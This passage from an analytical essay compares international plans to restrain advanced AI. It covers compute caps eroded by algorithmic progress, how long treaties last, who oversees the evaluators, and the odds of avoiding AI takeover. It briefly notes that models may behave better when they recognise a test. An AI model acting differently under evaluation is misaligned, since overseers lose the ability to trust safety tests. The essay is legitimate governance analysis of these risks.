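| Aschenbrenner | The American lead lasts until researchers solve alignment | Spies steal the methods, or alignment takes years | None |
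| Hendrycks and colleagues | A state notices a rival's project in time and dares to attack it | The project is too fast or too well hidden | An earlier red line, which inspectors would enforce |
| AI Futures Project | Each side would destroy a cheat's chips and lose its own | A president hesitates | None |
| OpenAI | Every frontier developer accepts the limits | One refuses | None |
| Amodei | Regulators can tell when a model's abilities outrun its safeguards | Congress passes no law, or nobody sets thresholds | Voluntary standards |
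| Bengio and colleagues | Tests reveal a dangerous ability in time | Models behave better when they recognise a test | Wide safety margins |
| Chan and colleagues | Governments notice an intelligence explosion early | Companies do not report what they see | Emergency plans and defences |

Some of these fallbacks would bring back the danger the plan was meant to remove. MIRI's last resort could start a war. If the United States lifted Aguirre's pause, the race would resume. Emergency plans are better fallbacks because they would still help if monitoring failed completely.

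### Better methods against a fixed cap

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at a fixed compute cap can match a run that would have needed g^t times as much compute at the start.

Published estimates of g vary widely, partly because developers rarely publish their training compute and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60, based on models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess as about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

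GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. If progress in algorithms divides the compute needed to match a given model by g each year, a training run at the limit would match GPT-4 after ln 21 / ln g years and Grok 4 after ln 500 / ln g years. The dates below count from each model's release.

| Yearly gain (g) | Time to match GPT-4 | Date | Time to match Grok 4 | Date |
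|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 years | August 2027 | 9.0 years | 2034 |
| 3 | 2.8 years | December 2025 | 5.7 years | 2031 |
| 10 | 1.3 years | July 2024 | 2.7 years | 2028 |
| 60 | 9 months | December 2023 | 1.5 years | Early 2027 |

On every estimate here except the lowest, a developer could already match GPT-4 without exceeding MIRI's limit. Evidence from actual models supports this. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, which took only three times as much compute as the limit allows, as near the state of the art in August 2025. Matching GPT-4 is not dangerous in itself, but the compute needed to match a later, dangerous model could fall below the limit in the same way.

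This also applies to hidden projects. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI would leave unregistered, can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. By the dates in the last column, someone could start training a model as capable as Grok 4 on a cluster that no government would be looking for.

MIRI's answer is to ban research into better methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A ban that slowed progress fivefold would make every time in the table five times as long. With such a ban, a run at the limit would match Grok 4 after 28 years at g = 3, which is long enough for a 20-year halt, but after about 13 years at g = 10 and less than 8 years at g = 60.

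Nobody knows how much a ban would slow progress, though the compute cap itself might also slow it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the move from an older design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, developers made much of their progress by scaling up, which a cap would stop. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the estimate extends their results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's author also thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which a compute cap would not prevent.

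A cap would do less to stop people from inventing new methods, because that often takes little compute. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations studied. MIRI's plan would allow unregistered clusters up to twice that size. A halt lasting decades would therefore depend mainly on the research ban. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

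If the ban failed, the coalition could lower the limits, but it would then have to detect smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with efficiency gains of about threefold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

Aguirre's cap is more vulnerable because it is a thousand times higher and he would let research continue. At g = 3, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady. Limits on the model itself, such as Pachocki's and Amodei's, avoid this problem.

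### How long agreements last

Lowering a cap every year would require governments to keep cooperating, and some arms control agreements have lasted much longer than others. The INF treaty in the table banned most American and Soviet missiles with ranges between battlefield and intercontinental.

| Agreement | Lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | About 2 years | The United States withdrew under a new president |
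| INF treaty (1987) | 32 years | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it |
| START (1991), then New START | 32 years | Russia suspended New START in 2023 over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | 56 years so far | Still in force |

Amodei wants one or two extra years, the AI Futures Project's deal would last 11 years, ControlAI's ban would last 20, and MIRI's halt could last for decades or longer. Three of these four agreements lasted long enough for Plan A, but only one has lasted 50 years.

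The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty also understates how reliable a ban on superintelligence would need to be. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving, yet the treaty remains in force. If MIRI is right about the danger, even one such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

The table turns these lifetimes into rough odds. Plan A gives its deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The table extends that estimate by assuming a constant yearly risk, and compares it with an agreement that lasts 32 years on average.

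| Years needed | Chance of lasting, on the Plan A estimate | Chance of lasting, if the average life is 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 52% | 73% |
| 20 | 27% | 54% |
| 50 | 4% | 21% |

The yearly risk of the treaty collapsing might fall as governments got used to it, or rise as better methods made cheating easier. Either way, a fragile treaty could last long enough for a plan that needs two years, but a plan that needs 50 would require an unusually durable one.

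Better inspections would not have saved the agreements that ended. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation, but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting it as leaders and relative power change. He would start with narrow commitments, concessions that each side can reverse, and domestic laws that can remain in force after a change of leader.

Governments could also make leaving the treaty less useful. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft. They also considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that left the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, so the halt could outlast the agreement. They rejected this because it would end the useful work that chips do. Dismantling is the strongest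 protection against a short-lived treaty. Plan A does nearly the opposite, because its growing stock of chips would make a late collapse more dangerous than an early one.

### Who checks the overseer

Most of the plans also depend on someone's judgement about whether a training run is safe, a chip count is accurate or a model is aligned. MIRI's treaty relies mainly on rivalry between the US and China to protect against a bad overseer. Its technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, and each government also runs its own checks and has a strong reason to catch the other cheating.

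Rivalry between the United States and China is much less useful as a check when both want the same thing. The draft lets the Executive Council amend the treaty by consensus, while other members can only make recommendations. If both governments decided to loosen the limits, nobody else could stop them.

Both governments must approve a large training run, so one government's mistake is not enough to let a dangerous run begin. But both must also approve a challenge inspection, so either government can block the inspection of a suspicious site. Letting either government order an inspection would make the treaty safer, though governments with military secrets might then refuse to sign it.

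Plan A requires companies to publish their research and regulators to publish their evidence, which adds many more observers. Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Publication helps with all of these while people can still correct a mistake, but it helps much less at the handover to AI, which nobody can reverse.

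The companies' plans depend on a small number of evaluators. METR has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect both. Suppose two evaluators each miss one serious fault in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given fault 4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, for example because they rely on the same AI model to read transcripts, the figure is 20%, and the second evaluator catches nothing the first missed.

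Evaluators from different organisations, using different tools, would reduce this problem. They would also need access that a company could not withdraw after an embarrassing report, which is one reason to require companies by law to admit them, as Amodei proposes.

### Multiplying the steps

Any detailed plan can look hopeless because it has so many ways to fail. If a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps it is about 11%. This calculation is correct only if the steps are independent and all essential.

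The success of many steps in these plans has a common cause. Leaders who fear superintelligence enough to sign a treaty are also more likely to pay for inspectors and punish cheats. Suppose there is an 80% chance that leaders take the danger seriously, and each step succeeds 96% of the time if they do and 16% of the time if they do not. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now about 65%.

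Backups also raise the odds. If each of five independent steps worked 80% of the time, and had a backup that worked half the time when the step failed, each step would succeed 90% of the time and the whole plan 59% of the time. But when failures share a cause, a chain of steps becomes more reliable and backups become less reliable. If MIRI's treaty fails because leaders have stopped worrying about superintelligence, force is a poor backup, since those leaders would not bomb a data centre to prevent it either. Defences against engineered viruses are a better backup, since people want them for other reasons.

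Some failures also cause others. Barnett maps 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. For example, if states refuse international verification, restrictions on research may fail, and the resulting advances may let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks states could reverse their refusal, but that it would be almost impossible to undo those advances or prove that every copy of the model was gone. The order of the steps therefore matters as much as their number, and governments should guard most carefully against the failures they cannot reverse.

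A plan's success rate also means little unless it is compared with the chance of avoiding an AI takeover without the plan. If companies race, Lifland puts that chance at 25% and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. Suppose that a plan has a 33% chance of working and that a failure returns the world to the race. If governments try the plan, Lifland should then expect a 50% chance of avoiding takeover, and Greenblatt about 70%.

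The comparison changes if a failed plan leaves the world worse off than before. If failure always led to a takeover, the plan would have a 33% chance of avoiding one. In that case, Lifland should still prefer the plan, but Greenblatt should prefer the race. For Greenblatt, the plan is worth trying only if the world would still have at least a 33% chance of avoiding a takeover after the plan failed.
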